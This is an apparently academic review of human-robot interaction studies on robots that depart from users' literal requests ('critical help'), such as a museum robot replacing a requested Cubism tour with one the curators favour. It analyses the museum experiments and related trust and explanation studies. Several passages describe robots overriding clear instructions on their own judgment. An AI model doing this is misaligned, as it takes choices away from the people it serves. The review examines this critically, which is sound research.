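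The group that got only a description averaged 0.06, the group that also got a reason averaged 0.23, and the group that got a description, a reason and a counterfactual averaged 0.03. Love, Andriella and Alenyà report that the reason significantly improved predictions and that adding the counterfactual removed the benefit. However, individual scores varied so much that, in a simple comparison of these averages, both differences would be well within what chance could produce, so the finding needs repeating before designers rely on it.

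Love, Andriella and Alenyà suggest that the counterfactual may have overloaded people, though they did not measure mental effort. They also suggest it may have given a false impression of the robot's intentions, for instance that it wanted to talk to someone else and had settled for Person A. Their result seems to conflict with Sukkerd and colleagues' finding that descriptions of alternative routes helped people judge a robot's plan. But those descriptions told people what another plan would have achieved, whereas the counterfactuals in the entrance hall described how the robot's decision depended on its surroundings.

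For critical help, telling the user what alternative is available is more useful than telling her what would have changed the robot's decision. A visitor who wanted Cubism can act on "The Cubism tour was available, and I can open it now," but gains much less from "If the curators had rated Cubism more highly, I would have opened it." The robot could start with a sentence or two covering the request, the reason for the departure and the alternative, and keep the rest of its log for follow-up questions.

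### Speaking before or after the event

LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) found in *Reactive or Proactive?* that people rated a robot better when it explained a failure in advance. They showed 186 people videos of a robot that had to pick up a screw and place it in a container. In each video, an experimenter caused a problem by emptying the screw bin, moving it or putting the container out of reach. One version of the robot only reported that it couldn't complete its task. Another explained the failure afterwards by naming the step that had gone wrong. A third monitored the conditions it needed for each step and spoke as soon as it detected that one was not met. Everyone saw all three versions, each with a different problem.

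| | Reported only the failure | Explained afterwards | Explained in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 3.66 | 4.08 | 4.47 |
| Perceived intelligence, from 1 to 7 | 3.57 | 4.12 | 4.55 |
| Appropriate timing, from 1 to 7 | 3.76 | 4.35 | 5.52 |
| Identified the cause when the bin was empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Identified the cause when the bin had moved | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Identified the cause when the container was out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |
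| Number who preferred this version | 7 | 49 | 127 |

The robot that spoke in advance also gave better information. It could say which condition was missing, while the robot that spoke afterwards might say only that it couldn't pick up the screw because it couldn't detect one, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from timing. Content evidently affected the timing ratings too, because people rated the later explanation as better timed than the bare failure report, although both came at the same moment.

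Speaking early might matter more for critical help than it did in these videos. A robot giving critical help can usually do what the user asked, so the user could tell it to carry out the original request. The robot in the videos could not do its task, and LeMasurier and colleagues' participants were watching recordings and couldn't intervene.

Other research suggests that people value explanations partly because they want to fix problems. Han and Yanco (2020), in *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures*, studied reactions to a robot that could not pick up an object it was supposed to hand over. Participants wanted an explanation, not just a non-verbal cue, because they had expected the robot to be able to do as they asked and, if it couldn't, they wanted to be able to fix the problem.

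An explanation given afterwards also has to refer to a scene that may have changed. Han and Yanco (2023), in *Communicating Missing Causal Information to Explain a Robot's Past Behavior*, showed 665 people videos of a robot replaying a task after the objects had gone. Participants had to work out where the robot had picked up an object, what it had driven around and where it had put the object down. They did best when the robot combined the replay with speech and markers projected onto the surroundings. In the shop example, the queue may be gone by the time Anna walks past. The robot would be more convincing if it told her when it had seen the queue, and even more so if it had taken a photograph.

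Some people would rather hear very little at any stage. In *When to Explain* (Love, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026), a robot fetched objects for eight older adults, average age 82, in their own homes. In different trials it announced its plan, warned that it might fail, gave progress updates or described afterwards what had happened. Participants mostly wanted it to get on with the job. "Just let it go for the bottle and don't overwhelm me any further," one said. But when the robot failed, they wanted more detail about the cause so they could fix it. One participant wanted to know about an obstacle in order to go and look at it.

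Six of the eight participants later discussed the robot in two groups of three, and some had changed their minds. One group now favoured longer explanations because the talking was a form of company. The other wanted explanations to be as short as possible, or none at all, even after a failure. With so few participants, these are only examples of how people may react, but they suggest that asking users once, at setup, how much a robot should say isn't enough. The robot should let users change the setting whenever they like.

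Several participants also wanted to tell the robot where to look, since they knew their homes better than it did. If the robot announces its plan, they can do this before it searches the wrong room.

### Asking first

A robot can avoid much of the difficulty by letting the user decide. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) describes a system that does this for vague requests. It learns what kinds of work a person likes to hand over by observing which tasks she does herself and which she gives to the robot, and by estimating how physically and mentally demanding each task is. If a university receptionist usually gives the robot tasks that involve walking and then says "assist the student", the robot might offer to escort the student to the washroom.

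When it receives a vague request, the system generates several possible tasks and gives each one two scores. Relevance measures how well the task fits the situation and recent events, and preference estimates how likely the user is to want help with it. The system multiplies the two:

overall score = relevance × preference

Suppose, with invented numbers, that fetching a cup scores 0.9 for relevance and 0.4 for preference, and carrying the laundry scores 0.6 and 0.8. The cup is more relevant, but the laundry ranks higher when the two scores are multiplied, at 0.48 to 0.36. The robot asks the user about the highest-ranked options and does the one she picks. It can add a reason based on what it has observed, such as seeing her in the laundry room two minutes earlier, or a benefit, such as saving her from lifting something heavy.

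This system would not replace Cubism with Surrealism, because when a request clearly defines a task, that task is the only candidate. A museum robot could still borrow the format by offering the requested tour alongside one or two alternatives, with reasons. If the visitor then picked Surrealism, the robot would be giving literal help and would have nothing to explain afterwards. The list must always include the requested tour, because a visitor who wants Cubism can't get it by choosing between Surrealism and Expressionism.

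The robot could instead announce the substitution and let the visitor object if she wants to, so that she doesn't have to answer. The three approaches compare as follows.

| Approach | What the robot might say | What the visitor can do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking first | "I can open Cubism, or Surrealism, which our curators rate more highly. Which would you like?" | Choose either tour | She has to answer a question each time |
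| Announcing | "I'm about to open Surrealism, which our curators rate more highly. Say 'Cubism' if you'd prefer that." | Stop the substitution | She may not hear, or may feel awkward about objecting |
| Explaining afterwards | "I opened Surrealism because our curators rate it more highly." | Correct the robot for next time | She can't get the time back |

### Cost, urgency and reversibility

Which approach is best depends on what a mistake would cost and how much trouble it would be to ask. As a rough rule, the robot should ask when

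p × L > q

where p is the chance that the user would refuse the substitute, L is her loss if the robot goes ahead anyway, and q is the cost of asking. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Anna would refuse shop B, and that the robot would then have to make a second trip of 25 minutes. The expected loss is 5 minutes. If it takes her a minute to answer a message, the robot should ask.

Urgency raises q, because things may get worse while the robot waits for an answer. In the imagined case where a museum visitor's sensors register an abnormal heart rate, the robot should call the ambulance and tell her that it is doing so. Reversibility lowers L. If the robot puts a coat in the wrong cupboard, Anna can easily move it, so a brief mention afterwards is enough. But the robot should ask before throwing the coat away, even if it is fairly sure she no longer wants it.

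Whether a user can reverse a substitution can depend on when they find out about it. A visitor can switch tours in seconds if the robot tells her about the substitution at the start. The museum robot explains only after the visit, when all she can do is come back another day. The robot could easily have asked her first, since it was already interviewing her about her tastes.

The rule is only as reliable as the robot's estimate of p, and robots often misjudge what people want. The loss must also include any annoyance at being overruled, which the user may feel even if she likes the substitute. When the robot can't estimate p or the loss with any confidence, it should ask before doing anything that would be hard to undo.

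Constant questions would defeat the purpose of delegating a task, so the robot should remember the answers. Once Anna has approved a different shop a few times, the robot could ask whether it may switch in future without checking. If she agrees, it would only need to announce each switch. Her agreement would give it the entitlement to take the initiative that Falcone and Castelfranchi describe. That permission should cover only what she agreed to, since someone who doesn't mind where her milk comes from may care a great deal about which pharmacy handles her prescriptions.

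### What OpenAI's rules say about departures

Similar questions arise for the language models that increasingly help robots interpret requests. PARAssist, for example, uses OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to propose tasks. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as interpret specific instructions. That would let them judge well when their instructions don't cover a case, without departing from what people intend or escaping human oversight.

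Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the parts of the Model Spec most relevant to critical help. A new subsection explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. The Spec also says models should be truthful about what they know, what they do and what they are unsure of, and should strengthen people's ability to choose for themselves. Developers direct applications within boundaries OpenAI sets, and users direct the model's work within the resulting constraints.

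These principles give a model some room to depart from what a user literally asks for, particularly where following the request would defeat the user's purpose. They offer less support for replacing a clear request with something the model expects the user to prefer. A visitor who asks for Cubism has said which tour she wants, so a model that respects her ability to choose would presumably open that tour and suggest Surrealism. A museum, as the developer, could still tell the model to favour certain tours, but the model would have to be truthful about what it was doing.

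Models do not yet fully meet the aim stated in the Spec. *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, says that OpenAI acknowledges this and is exploring new training methods. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) sees little change in substance from the previous version and complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. One difficult case is a visitor who plainly asks for Cubism when the model has good evidence that they would enjoy Surrealism more.

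## What the museum experiments found about satisfaction and surprise

Cantucci, Falcone and their colleague Marco Marini have published two museum experiments on critical help, the 26-person pilot of 2022 and a study of 84 visitors. In both, people were less satisfied with the robot's choice when it departed from their request, but in the larger study they liked the resulting tour more. The robot explained itself in both experiments, but the only published results on explanation come from six people in the pilot.

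### The pilot's ratings

At the end of each tour in the pilot, Nao asked five questions, and the visitor answered each aloud with a number from 1 to 5. Eleven visitors had received literal help and 15 had received critical help. Cantucci and Falcone published every visitor's ratings, which give these averages:

| Question | Literal help | Critical help |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the length of the visit | 4.27 | 4.00 |
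| Satisfaction with the quality of the artworks | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Satisfaction with the number of artworks | 4.00 | 3.93 |
| Surprise at the recommended period | 1.27 | 4.07 |
| Satisfaction with the recommendation | 4.36 | 3.00 |

(Two published versions of the ratings disagree about one visitor's view of the length. The other version would make the first figure 4.45.)

The researchers analysed only the last two questions. The gap of 1.36 points in satisfaction with the recommendation is statistically significant (p = 0.010) and large, at 1.11 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If you picked one visitor from each group at random, the one who got literal help would be more satisfied about 81% of the time, counting a tie as half. But the estimate is very imprecise because the groups were so small. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.35 to 2.4 points, so the true gap could be minor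 or more than half the length of the scale.

The researchers also report that 73% of the visitors who got critical help rated it positively. They counted any rating of 3 or more as positive, and 3 is the midpoint of the scale. Only seven of these 15 visitors gave a 4 or 5, compared with nine of the 11 who got literal help.

Satisfaction with critical help averaged 3.00, but people were divided. Seven were satisfied, four gave a 3, nobody gave a 2, and four gave a 1. Woźniak, De Tommaso and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Robot Autonomy on Sense of Control and Trust*, found a similar split in an online game. When a robot disobeyed players to get them a better result, ratings of its cooperativeness clustered around two values.

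### Who received which kind of help

The selection heuristic decided who got literal help and who got critical help, so assignment was not random, and no favourite period appears in both groups. The literal-help group had asked for Greek art, Gothic art, sixteenth-century Italian painting, Caravaggio, eighteenth-century painting or contemporary art. The critical-help group had asked for Baroque, eighteenth-century sculpture, Romanticism, Impressionism, Art Nouveau, Cubism or Futurism. The pilot's two groups therefore differed in taste as well as in the help they got, and they might have rated even the same tour differently.

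The ratings of the artworks are some evidence against this worry. If people who like Cubism were harsher critics than people who like Gothic art, they should have rated the artworks lower too, but the two groups' ratings were almost equal. The difference in surprise must also be largely due to the substitution, since someone who asks for Gothic art and gets it has little reason to be surprised. The experiment would have settled the matter if, whenever the rule selected a substitute, the robot had chosen at random between opening it and opening the visitor's favourite.

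The published tables also list only 24 distinct visitor numbers for the 26 sets of ratings, because 4 and 5 each appear twice. This is probably a labelling mistake, but if two people took part twice, the statistical test's assumption that all 26 sets were independent was wrong.

### Why some visitors were dissatisfied

Three of the four visitors who gave the recommendation a 1 had lost more than their favourite period. They also got less descriptive detail than they had asked for. Sorting the 15 visitors by detail gives a striking pattern:

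| Detail compared with the request | Visitors | Satisfaction with the recommendation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| More | 3 | 5, 4, 4 | 4.33 |
| The same | 8 | 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3, 1 | 3.13 |
| Less | 4 | 4, 1, 1, 1 | 1.75 |

In the literal-help group, by contrast, both visitors who got less detail than they wanted gave the recommendation a 5. Perhaps people rely more on descriptions of art they did not choose. This is only a hypothesis, because it rests on a handful of people and a search for patterns after the fact. But it would be easy to test, and if it is right, a robot that replaces someone's favourite period should at least give them the level of detail they wanted.

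The same three visitors rated the quality of the artworks at 1 or 2, while nobody else in the critical-help group went below 3. They apparently just thought the substitute tour was poor. The fourth, user 22, asked for Baroque, got fifteenth-century painting, and gave the artworks a 5 but the recommendation a 1. This visitor seems to have admired the pictures but objected to the robot's choice.

The group averages fit user 22's case better than the other three cases. Visitors who got critical help liked the artworks about as much as the others did, but were much less satisfied with the recommendation. The pilot's main question combined satisfaction with the outcome and satisfaction with the robot's behaviour, and the artwork ratings suggest that most of the gap came from behaviour. An explanation is more likely to close a gap caused by behaviour than one caused by the artworks, because it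 can change what a visitor thinks of the robot's decision but not the quality of the artworks.

### What changed after the explanation

After the survey, the robot explained its choice to every visitor and asked whether they wanted to answer the questions again. Six did, three from each group.

| Visitor | Asked for | Got | Surprise, before and after | Satisfaction, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
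| 2 | Sixteenth-century Italian painting | The same | 1, then 2 | 5, then 5 |
| 9 | Sixteenth-century Italian painting | The same | 2, then 2 | 3, then 3 |
| 16 | Eighteenth-century painting | The same | 2, then 2 | 5, then 5 |
| 3 | Baroque | Caravaggio | 4, then 4 | 4, then 4 |
| 10 | Impressionism | Expressionism | 5, then 4 | 1, then 4 |
| 21 | Cubism | Surrealism | 3, then 5 | 3, then 4 |

Among the three visitors who got critical help, average satisfaction rose from 2.67 to 4.00 after a short speech, but user 10 accounted for three of the four points gained. Their average surprise rose slightly, from 4.00 to 4.33. Among the visitors who got literal help, user 2's surprise rose by one point, although the researchers write that neither rating changed in this group.

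The most interesting result in the pilot came from user 10, who had given the artworks the lowest possible rating but became satisfied with the recommendation after the explanation. The researchers published visitors' second answers only for surprise and satisfaction, so user 10 may also have come to like the artworks more. If not, the explanation improved the visitor's opinion of the robot's decision but not of the artworks.

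The data do not support the researchers' conclusion that satisfaction would have been higher overall if everyone had answered again. The other 12 visitors who got critical help also heard the explanation and chose to keep their ratings, including three of the four who had given a 1. Some may have wanted to go home, but the simplest assumption is that most had not changed their minds. If none of them had, the critical-help group's average would have risen from 3.00 to 3.27, still more than a point below the literal-help group's.

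Three of the six visitors who accepted the robot's offer to answer again repeated their earlier ratings, so a change of mind was evidently not the only reason to accept. Self-selection may therefore have distorted the result less than it could have. Still, visitors persuaded by the explanation had an obvious reason to answer again, while those irritated by it may have preferred to end the conversation.

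The six also gave their answers to the robot they were judging. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) found in *Are People Polite to Computers?* that people rated a computer more favourably when that computer asked for the rating than when they answered on a different machine or on paper. People are probably even more polite to a small humanoid that has just explained its good intentions and then asks whether they would like to reconsider. The first ratings had the same problem, but the robot had not yet hinted that a different answer might be welcome.

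Most importantly, nobody answered the survey twice without hearing an explanation in between. User 10 might have given a higher rating anyway after thinking for a few minutes, and someone who has given the lowest rating can only move up. The three visitors who got literal help are a poor substitute for a control group, because two of them had already given a 5 and could not go higher.

In a proper test, the robot would explain its choice to a random half of the visitors who got critical help, and someone else would collect everyone's ratings. If ratings varied as much as in the pilot, the researchers would need roughly 120 people in each half to reliably detect a half-point benefit. Giving a third group an equally long speech without reasons would help show whether people respond to the reasons or just to the attention.

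Cantucci and Falcone's first report on these 26 visitors lists four phases, ending with the survey, and includes no explanation phase, so readers cannot tell whether the researchers planned the before-and-after comparison from the start. The result justifies a larger experiment, but it is weak evidence that explanations make critical help more acceptable. *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interaction* (Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid, 2025) adds a small reason for caution, because it found that a robot's explanations did not significantly affect trust.

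### The 84-visitor study

*Redefining User Expectations*, published in December 2023, fixed the pilot's most serious flaw by giving every visitor both kinds of help. The researchers recruited 49 men and 35 women who had just seen the exhibitions at the Palazzo delle Esposizioni in Rome. Each visitor took two virtual tours with Nao, one literal and one critical, and rated each tour immediately afterwards. The robot picked the order of the tours at random.

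The critical help was also milder than in the pilot. The robot built each tour from a collection of 344 artworks instead of opening a ready-made one. For literal help, it chose the most relevant works from the period the visitor had asked for. For critical help, it could add important works from similar periods, and it considered how crowded the simulated rooms were. A visitor who asked for Cubism could see some Cubist pictures alongside others, whereas in the pilot she got none.

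Cantucci, Marini and Falcone, in *Effects of Robot’s Adaptive Autonomy on Users Experience in a Museum Scenario*, a 2024 account of the same experiment, give the averages, with standard deviations in brackets here:

| Measure | Literal help | Critical help |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 3.17 (1.00) | 3.52 (1.11) |
| Behaviour satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 3.82 (1.04) | 3.48 (0.94) |
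| Surprise, from −5 to 5 | 3.25 (0.83) | 3.49 (0.88) |

All three differences were statistically significant in the researchers' models. They had predicted that critical help would score higher on every measure, but it scored 0.34 points lower on behaviour satisfaction. It scored 0.35 points higher on the other satisfaction measure. Both differences are about a third of a standard deviation, so the loss in behaviour satisfaction is only a quarter of the gap in the pilot. The gap may be smaller because the robot overrode less of the request, though the questions and the design also changed.

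#### Crowding and the quality of the tour

Visitors may have preferred the critical tours because they could see the pictures and hear the descriptions better. Before the first tour, the robot asked each visitor how much crowding she would tolerate. It simulated crowds by putting visual noise over the pictures and background noise over its descriptions. The robot used her answer only on critical tours. On literal tours, it chose works for their relevance alone, so it could include a famous picture that the noise made hard to see.

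The robot helped the visitor by avoiding the noise, but she had stated this preference herself, so the robot did not need to infer it or change the period to satisfy it. The researchers take the higher outcome satisfaction as evidence that inferring unstated wishes is valuable. To support that, they would have needed to compare the critical tour with one that kept to the requested period and avoided the crowds. Most people who ask for Cubism and say they dislike crowds would probably expect that second tour.

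#### The order of the tours

The effect of critical help on outcome satisfaction depended on which tour came first, with a significant interaction between the kind of help and the order (p = 0.003). Visitors who began with critical help liked it significantly more than the literal tour that followed, while visitors who began with literal help showed no significant difference between the two (p = 1.00 after correction for multiple comparisons). These results contradict the researchers' statement that critical help improved satisfaction regardless of order. The published confidence interval for the interaction contains a misprint, since its upper limit, 0.03, is below its lower limit, 0.06.

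This does not necessarily mean that critical help has no advantage of its own. Suppose that visitors rate a critical tour 0.35 points above a literal one, and that by the second tour they are a little bored and take off 0.35 points whatever they see. When critical help comes first, the two effects add up:

0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70

When literal help comes first, they cancel out:

0.35 − 0.35 = 0

This would produce the reported pattern, and averaging over the two orders would still correctly estimate the effect of critical help. But the first tour may also have changed how people saw the second. Someone who has just seen masterpieces from several periods may find a tour of one period narrow. If so, the average exaggerates the benefit for a visitor who takes only one tour.

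The best check would be to compare only the first tours, because visitors in a real museum don't usually get both versions. Readers cannot make that comparison because the published averages combine first and second tours.

#### The question about the robot's behaviour

The behaviour question favoured literal help because it compared the robot's choice with the visitor's stated habits. A visitor who was delighted by the robot's initiative could still answer that a mixed tour matched those habits less well, so the lower score may show only that visitors noticed the difference.

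In the referees' comments on *Redefining User Expectations*, which the journal published, one referee asked how this measure differed from satisfaction with the tour. The researchers had called it satisfaction with the robot's "performance". They agreed that the name could mislead, changed it to "behaviour", and explained that it measured how satisfied people were with the way the robot had treated the task they gave it. This is sensible to measure, but the researchers chose the new name after visitors had answered the question, and the question was not about how the robot treated the task. "How do you feel about the robot changing your tour?" would have been much closer to what the researchers said they measured.

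The study gives reasonable evidence that people can like a substitute while being less happy with the choice that led to it. It does not show that they resented the robot's initiative, though a designer would most want to know whether they did.

#### The missing explanation results

The researchers collected data on explanation and trust in the same experiment but left both out of the article. When a referee asked why, they replied that each subject had its own extensive literature and needed a separate paper. In 2024, Cantucci and colleagues still left the effect of the explanations to a future study. In *The Role of Robot Competence, Autonomy, and Personality on Trust Formation*, Cantucci, Marini and Falcone (2025) studied how a robot's characteristics affect people's trust and their willingness to delegate tasks. The group does not seem to have published the explanation results since.

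The 84 people who had experienced both kinds of help could have said much more about explanation than the six in the pilot. According to the article, the explanation did not affect the published ratings, presumably because visitors gave their ratings before hearing it. If so, the ratings show how people react to critical help before the robot explains it.

### Whether surprise should fall

We might expect a good explanation to make a choice less surprising, and the theory in *Why Some Surprises Are More Surprising than Others* supports this. Foster and Keane (2015) propose that surprise is a person's sense of how much mental work it takes to explain an event. If a power cut stops the Cubism tour from opening, the visitor is only mildly surprised, because she can explain it at once even though she didn't expect it. If the tour opens and every picture is upside down, she is more surprised because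 that is much harder to explain.

Across eight experiments, Foster and Keane found that the difficulty of explaining an event was the best predictor of how surprising people found it. Giving people part of an explanation reduced their surprise, while asking them to find three explanations instead of one increased it. On this account, a robot that supplies the explanation should reduce the visitor's surprise, because she has less to work out herself.

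User 10's surprise fell from 5 to 4, but user 21's rose from 3 to 5. The theory can accommodate both results, because an explanation can also give the user something new to make sense of. By the end of the tour, user 21 may have assumed that the Cubism tour was unavailable, which is wrong but easy to understand. The robot then revealed that curators had rated Cubism as low in relevance and that their ratings had overridden the request. Someone who knows a little about modern art might well find that harder to make sense of than an unavailable tour. If the robot also named Expressionism when the visitor had just seen Surrealism, as the published example suggests, the mismatch would have added to the confusion.

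Low surprise is therefore a poor sign that a visitor understands what happened. She may have found a simple explanation that is false, and the true one may surprise her more, at least at first.

The wording of the pilot's question adds to the uncertainty. In the published English version, the robot asked how surprised visitors "were" but how satisfied they "are". A visitor who took this literally would report the same surprise twice, because even a good explanation could not change how she had felt when the tour began. Users 10 and 21 must have understood the question differently or remembered their first reaction differently.

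#### Pleasant and unpleasant surprise

A museum might not want to reduce surprise, since discovering something unexpected is one of the pleasures of a visit. The pilot's scale could not distinguish that pleasure from dismay. Of the 15 visitors who got critical help, the five who rated their surprise 3 gave the recommendation an average of 3.8, and the six who rated it 5 gave an average of 2.5, though three of those six gave the recommendation a 1 and the others gave it a 3, a 4 and a 5.

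The larger study avoided this problem with a scale that ran from negative to positive surprise, but the scale combined how surprised people were with how much they liked the surprise. Visitors gave literal help an average of 3.25. If the scale measured only how surprised they were, that score would mean that getting the period they had asked for surprised them a good deal. In the pilot, literal help scored 1.27 on a scale that started at 1.

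Cantucci, Falcone and Marini suggest that visitors were surprised by meeting the robot and by how well it chose artworks. Both are possible, but some visitors probably used the surprise scale to rate how pleased they were. In the larger study, each extra point of satisfaction with the robot's behaviour went with 0.88 more points of surprise, whereas in the pilot the more surprised visitors tended to be less satisfied.

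The order in which visitors received the types of help also affected their surprise. In the researchers' model, visitors who began with critical help scored 0.92 points lower on surprise, a larger effect than the 0.76 points that critical help added. Their surprise evidently depended partly on what they had already seen the robot do.

On such a scale, it is unclear in advance whether a good explanation should raise or lower the score. Suppose one visitor finds the substitution baffling and unpleasant and answers −4, while another finds it delightful and answers 4. If the explanation makes the choice seem natural to both, each score should move towards 0. The first visitor's change would look like an improvement and the second's like a loss, while their average would stay at 0. With averages already above 3, an explanation that cleared up everyone's confusion could easily lower the score.

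Researchers could avoid this by asking the visitor separately how unexpected the choice was, how pleasant it was and how well she understands it. The third question matters most for judging an explanation. Testing her understanding would be better still, for instance by asking what the robot would do if she requested Cubism again, because people can feel that they understand a choice when they don't.

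#### Measuring the conflicts directly

The group's own theory suggests more useful questions. In *A Cognitive Approach to Model Intelligent Collaboration in Human-Robot Interaction*, Cantucci and Falcone distinguish four conflicts that can arise when a robot goes beyond a request. The questions in the last column are suggestions that neither museum experiment included.

| Conflict | The visitor's reaction | A question that could reveal it |
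|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | She does not see the point of what the robot did | Why do you think the robot chose this tour? |
| Doubt | She suspects that the robot is serving someone else | Whose interests do you think the robot considered? |
| Susceptibility | She finds the robot's behaviour unacceptable | Did you mind the robot changing your tour? |
| Refusal | She thinks the robot had no right to make the choice | Should the robot be allowed to change a tour without asking? |

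Cantucci and Falcone hold that a robot has to address at least the user's misunderstandings and doubts, and can do so by explaining its reasoning. A single satisfaction score cannot show whether it succeeded. User 10's score may have risen from 1 to 4 because the choice finally made sense, because the robot now seemed well-meaning, or because the user was being polite. Knowing the reason would also help the robot decide what to do next. If a visitor misunderstood, a clearer explanation may be enough, but if she thinks the robot had no right to choose, it should ask her first next time.

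## What other experiments found about explaining unexpected behaviour

Only six museum visitors rated the robot again after hearing its explanation, too few to show whether explanations help. Other researchers have run larger or better-controlled experiments with robots that left an agreed route, refused a call for help or replaced a task they could not do. None of these experiments tested explanations from a robot that had to guess what a user would prefer to what they had clearly asked for, so the results apply only partly to critical help.

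### Leaving the agreed route

*The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024) came closest to testing critical help. In the experiment, 82 people carried out a virtual military mission with a four-legged robot. Each team had to reach a drop zone in time for a helicopter to deliver supplies. The robot led, and the participant followed, counting barrels that might contain explosives. Beforehand, the researchers showed participants a video of the planned route and told them to follow it strictly because the helicopter pilot was working to the same plan. On a training run, the robot kept to the route and crossed the river by a bridge. On the real mission, it turned off early towards a dried-up riverbed that the participant could not yet see.

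The robot stayed silent throughout for half of the participants. For the other half, it gave regular updates and, at the turn, a reason: "A faster alternative route has been detected, because the river had dried up." Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness from 1 to 7. The silent robot's rating fell after the turn, while the talking robot's held steady, leaving a gap of 1.2 points.

The robot that explained itself also talked more, which might account for part of the gap. But it also gave updates during the training run, when it scored no differently from the silent robot, so most of the gap probably came from the reason it gave.

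Half of the participants in each group then read that the shortcut had worked and the team had arrived two minutes early. The rest read that the riverbed had turned to quicksand and the team had missed the drop. At the end, success added 1.6 points and the explanation added 0.8. A silent robot that succeeded therefore scored about 0.8 points higher than a robot that explained itself and failed, although with some 20 people in each group this difference could be chance (p = 0.138). The explanation did not soften the effect of failure, although Kox and colleagues had expected it to. Museum visitors hear the explanation after the tour, when they already know how good the substitute was, so the result can influence their judgement before the explanation does.

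The explanation raised ratings of the robot's ability and integrity but not of its benevolence. This makes sense because a fact about a river shows that the robot is observant and has a reason for its behaviour, but not that it cares about its partner. Similarly, a fact about the tour may not reassure a museum visitor who doubts the robot's benevolence because they suspect it is promoting a collection.

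The robot changed the action to achieve a result its partner wanted, which fits the definition of critical help. But they shared the goal of arriving on time, so the robot only had to supply a missing fact. The museum robot also has to persuade the visitor that it has guessed her goal correctly.

Lyons, Hamdan and Vo (2023), in *Explanations and trust*, showed 148 people online videos of a search-and-rescue robot that followed its planned path on one search and left it on a later one. The robot and a human held a debriefing after each search, and the researchers tested four versions of what the robot said about the deviation. Trust in the robot fell after the deviation, as did ratings of its ability, benevolence and integrity. Trust and ratings fell least when the robot explained why it had deviated by showing that it was aware of its surroundings.

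Like Nao, that robot explained itself afterwards, so a late explanation can evidently still protect some trust. However, the viewers were watching videos and lost nothing by the detour. When the robot left the path, they also held it more responsible and the human less. Similarly, a visitor on a dull tour can blame the robot if it chose the tour for her, instead of only herself or the museum.

### Refusing a request

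Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, tracked trust for longer after a robot let people down. In their firefighting game, 38 people searched a building with a robot that could help put out the larger fires. Halfway through, the player called the robot, which declined because it was leading someone out of the building where the player couldn't see them. It told 19 players only "I'm busy." It told the other 19 that it couldn't come yet because it had to help someone evacuate first. Either way, it came 30 seconds later and the game continued. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 at intervals.

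| Robot's message | Just before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy." | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| A reason | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Giving a reason did little to reduce the initial drop in trust, but players who received one ended the game with almost as much trust as before the refusal. Their final ratings were significantly higher than the other group's (p = 0.026). Webb and colleagues suggest that people react emotionally to a rejection first and think about the reason later. It may also have helped that players could see the robot's behaviour match its reason, which they could not do with "I'm busy". The robot had said that it needed to do something else first, and it came half a minute later.

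The recovery looks weaker on a 20-question trust scale that players completed before and after the game. The average fell by 6.35 points among players who received no proper reason and by 5.79 among those who did. These falls are almost the same size, although Webb and colleagues emphasise that only the larger one was statistically significant. The reason may have improved players' trust in the moment more than their overall opinion of the robot. Still, ratings of whether the robot had integrity and acted as part of the team rose in the group given a proper reason and fell in the other.

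The comparison message was also rather rude, so better manners may explain some of the benefit. To measure the effect of the reason alone, the researchers would need a third group whose robot politely declined without saying why.

A refusal differs from critical help because the person gets nothing in place of what she requested. The robot also had an excellent reason, since almost anyone would agree that getting a person out of a burning building comes first. A museum robot's decision to put the curators' wishes first is much harder to justify, and the players' forgiveness is little evidence of whether visitors would accept it.

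Webb and colleagues also describe an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's directions during a navigation task. Explanations that blamed outside circumstances repaired trust best, and those that blamed a lack of integrity did worst. The dry river and the surroundings that the search-and-rescue robot mentioned were also outside circumstances. A museum robot can truthfully blame outside circumstances when a room is crowded, but not when it has replaced a tour because its own rule favours another.

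### Asking permission and giving reasons

An explanation made no measurable difference when a robot entered a space that people had good reason to expect it to stay out of. In *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interactions*, Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid (2025) seated each of 20 participants inside an area marked with red tape and told them that no robot should enter it. While the participant worked on a dot-to-dot puzzle, Pepper, a humanoid robot, approached. It had to enter the taped area to scan the puzzle.

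Each participant met the robot four times. It either asked for permission or came in without asking, and it either gave its reason or did not. When it came in without asking, it gave the reason only afterwards. People trusted the robot significantly more when it asked (p < 0.001), but explaining had no significant effect on trust (p = 0.491). The trust score included questions about whether people understood the robot's behaviour and whether its explanation was helpful, both of which should have favoured the robot that explained itself.

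Comparing asking with explaining is unfair, because a robot that gets permission has not broken the rule and has no trust to repair. For critical help, it is more useful to compare the two occasions when the robot came in uninvited. Trust was slightly lower when the robot explained itself, but the difference could easily be chance. With 20 people, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit from explaining.

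The interviews suggest why the explanation failed. One participant said that hearing the reason after the robot had crossed did not comfort them. Another was offended that it had crossed to get information, and hesitated to show it the puzzle. The reason reduced this participant's discomfort, but not enough to make the behaviour acceptable. A few found the robot "sassier" when it acted without asking, especially when it also gave its reason. Two others thought the task was so simple that they needed no explanation.

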